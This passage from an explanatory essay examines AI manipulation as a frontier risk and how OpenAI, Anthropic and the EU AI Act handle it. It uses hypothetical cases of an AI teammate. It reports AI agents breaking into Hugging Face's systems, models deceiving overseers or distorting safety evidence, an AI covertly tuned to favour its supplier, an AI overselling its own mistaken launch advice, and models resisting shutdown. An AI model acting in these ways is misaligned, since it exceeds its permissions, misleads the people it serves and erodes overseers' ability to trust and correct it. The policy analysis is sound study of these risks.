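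The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion did not even become a "research category", OpenAI's term for a capability it studies but does not yet track. Parts of persuasion are still covered by research categories. One includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help) by a model acting on its own, and another includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model.

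OpenAI is revising these rules. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was already doing so. The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), deals mainly with cyberattacks and control of the company's own models. In it, OpenAI promises to train models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, but does not mention persuasion. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of alignment, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring.

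OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec may matter more for an AI teammate. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Spec's five core values now include honesty and transparency, and human agency, which means helping users make their own decisions. These values apply to ordinary conversations, whatever the scale of the harm. But OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

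### Anthropic's position

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

The policy covers manipulation as something a model might do by itself. Its threshold for misaligned AI concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects a developer will eventually need evidence that such models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". It thinks the danger will arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety. This resembles an AI teammate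 misleading its colleagues, except that the colleagues are AI researchers and the result could be a global catastrophe.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act does not depend on a developer's own thresholds. Article 5 prohibits selling or using an AI system that manipulates people, if it meets three conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
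2. **Distorted behaviour.** The technique has the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have.
3. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the supplier did not intend harm, but its harm condition is hard to meet. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, whereas they also count damage to a person's ability to reason. If the AI in the launch case embarrassed the designer into approving a launch that was not likely to hurt anyone, it would have manipulated her without breaking Article 5.

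The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Emotions at work and disclosure

Since the same date, Article 5 has also banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's list of emotions includes embarrassment and shame but not physical states such as fatigue, so the ban does not cover a system that detects when a driver is tired.

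An AI teammate is therefore not allowed to study the designer's face on a video call to find out whether she is embarrassed about the last delay. It is probably allowed to infer this from her messages. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and exclude written text. Most of the manipulation in the experiments took place in writing, where this ban does not apply.

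Article 50 requires suppliers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left the dates for this duty and the two bans unchanged.

Article 50's labeling duty would have prevented a commercial product from copying the experiment in which AI members posed as Kevin, Stuart and Bob. It would help less on a team that already knows which member is the AI. Disclosing the AI's instructions worked better than a label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

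### The Code of Practice

The Act also places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must test their models, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, add safeguards where needed and report to the EU's AI Office.

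Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to assess manipulation for the European market, although their own frameworks have no threshold for it. Anthropic says it deals with such requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework.

The Code addresses the risk of strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, both relevant to an AI teammate. But five people planning a payments app are neither a large population nor, in the ordinary sense, high-stakes decision-makers. The Code might help them indirectly if a developer's safeguards against mass manipulation also made the model more honest in small groups.

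### Two cases

Suppose the launch team has to choose a payment processor, and the AI's supplier owns one of the candidates. The supplier has covertly tuned the AI to recommend that candidate, which charges 0.3 percentage points more than the best alternative. On €2 million of payments a year, following the recommendation would cost the team's employer an extra €6,000.

At another company, the supplier has no stake in the decision. The AI misreads the test logs and concludes that an app is ready. When an engineer objects, it apologises, adds two tables and again recommends launching, much as GPT-4 did with the BCG consultants. The team launches, and customers lose money.

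| Condition in Article 5 | AI tuned to favour the supplier's service | AI that oversells its own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Distorted decision | Met if the team would have chosen another service | May be met |
| Significant harm | Doubtful | Met if customers lose enough |

The covertly tuned AI probably escapes the ban because the harm is too small. The supplier might also argue that every company recommends its own products and that the Act does not treat lawful advertising as manipulation in itself, but this is a weak defense when the team believes the advice is neutral. The EU's directive on misleading advertising may be a better remedy, because it is meant to protect businesses and covers claims made in any form to promote a product. The employer might also have a claim under its contract. But these remedies only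 work if someone discovers the tuning, and Article 50 does not require the supplier to disclose it.

The answer could change if the same supplier misled 50,000 teams, which would together pay an extra €300 million a year. A regulator might consider that significant harm to a group, although the losses would fall on companies and the Act refers to harm to persons. The total would still be well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

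In the case of the AI that oversells its own mistake, harm may be easy to show, but nobody purposefully chose a manipulative technique. How the ban's wording applies is less clear if the developer's training rewarded replies that talk people out of their objections. One could then argue that the technique had a purpose even if no person intended it, but a supplier would surely dispute this. An honest error stated with too much confidence is probably outside the ban on any reading.

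The Act has rules on accuracy and human oversight that explicitly mention automation bias. But they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or promote, not to advice about a product launch. Even for those workplace systems, the rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, the team would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may well disclaim responsibility for wrong advice.

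The second gap is probably more important for teams. Researchers have watched a model defend wrong answers to professionals without being told to, whereas the evidence about covert goals comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the goal.

### Whether manipulation is a frontier risk

People who oppose a special threshold for manipulation can point out that it would be hard to set. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, differed by topic and country. A single score would hide these differences, and no accepted method converts a 10-point shift on a survey into deaths or dollars. A threshold based on persuasive efficacy would also penalise a model for giving good advice that people follow.

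Rules against misuse avoid some of these problems because they apply to what people do with a model. A company can close the accounts of a group running a propaganda campaign without deciding how persuasive its model is in general. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for such rules, or for society and regulators. Thresholds for the most advanced models would also miss smaller models, which developers can train to be almost as persuasive.

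Misuse rules depend on someone noticing the misuse. Investigators can trace the posts from a propaganda campaign, but it is harder to notice that a supplier has tuned an AI to favour its own service, because the AI's business advice is private and mostly accurate. These rules also do not apply when a model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to.

Measured capability has grown since April 2025, which is another reason to take the risk more seriously than OpenAI did then. Models have since persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters and professional canvassers. Google's threshold has also been useful, although no model is known to have reached it, because tracking manipulation gives a company more reason to pay for experiments on thousands of people. In September 2025, a Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for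 this capability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) presents its large study of manipulation as part of the same effort.

The difficulty of setting a threshold therefore weakens the case for restricting models at a particular score more than the case for testing them. Developers could measure manipulation before each major release and publish the results, including how often people reject the model's wrong advice, without first agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe. A company choosing an AI teammate could use those results even if every model on the market were far below Google's critical level.
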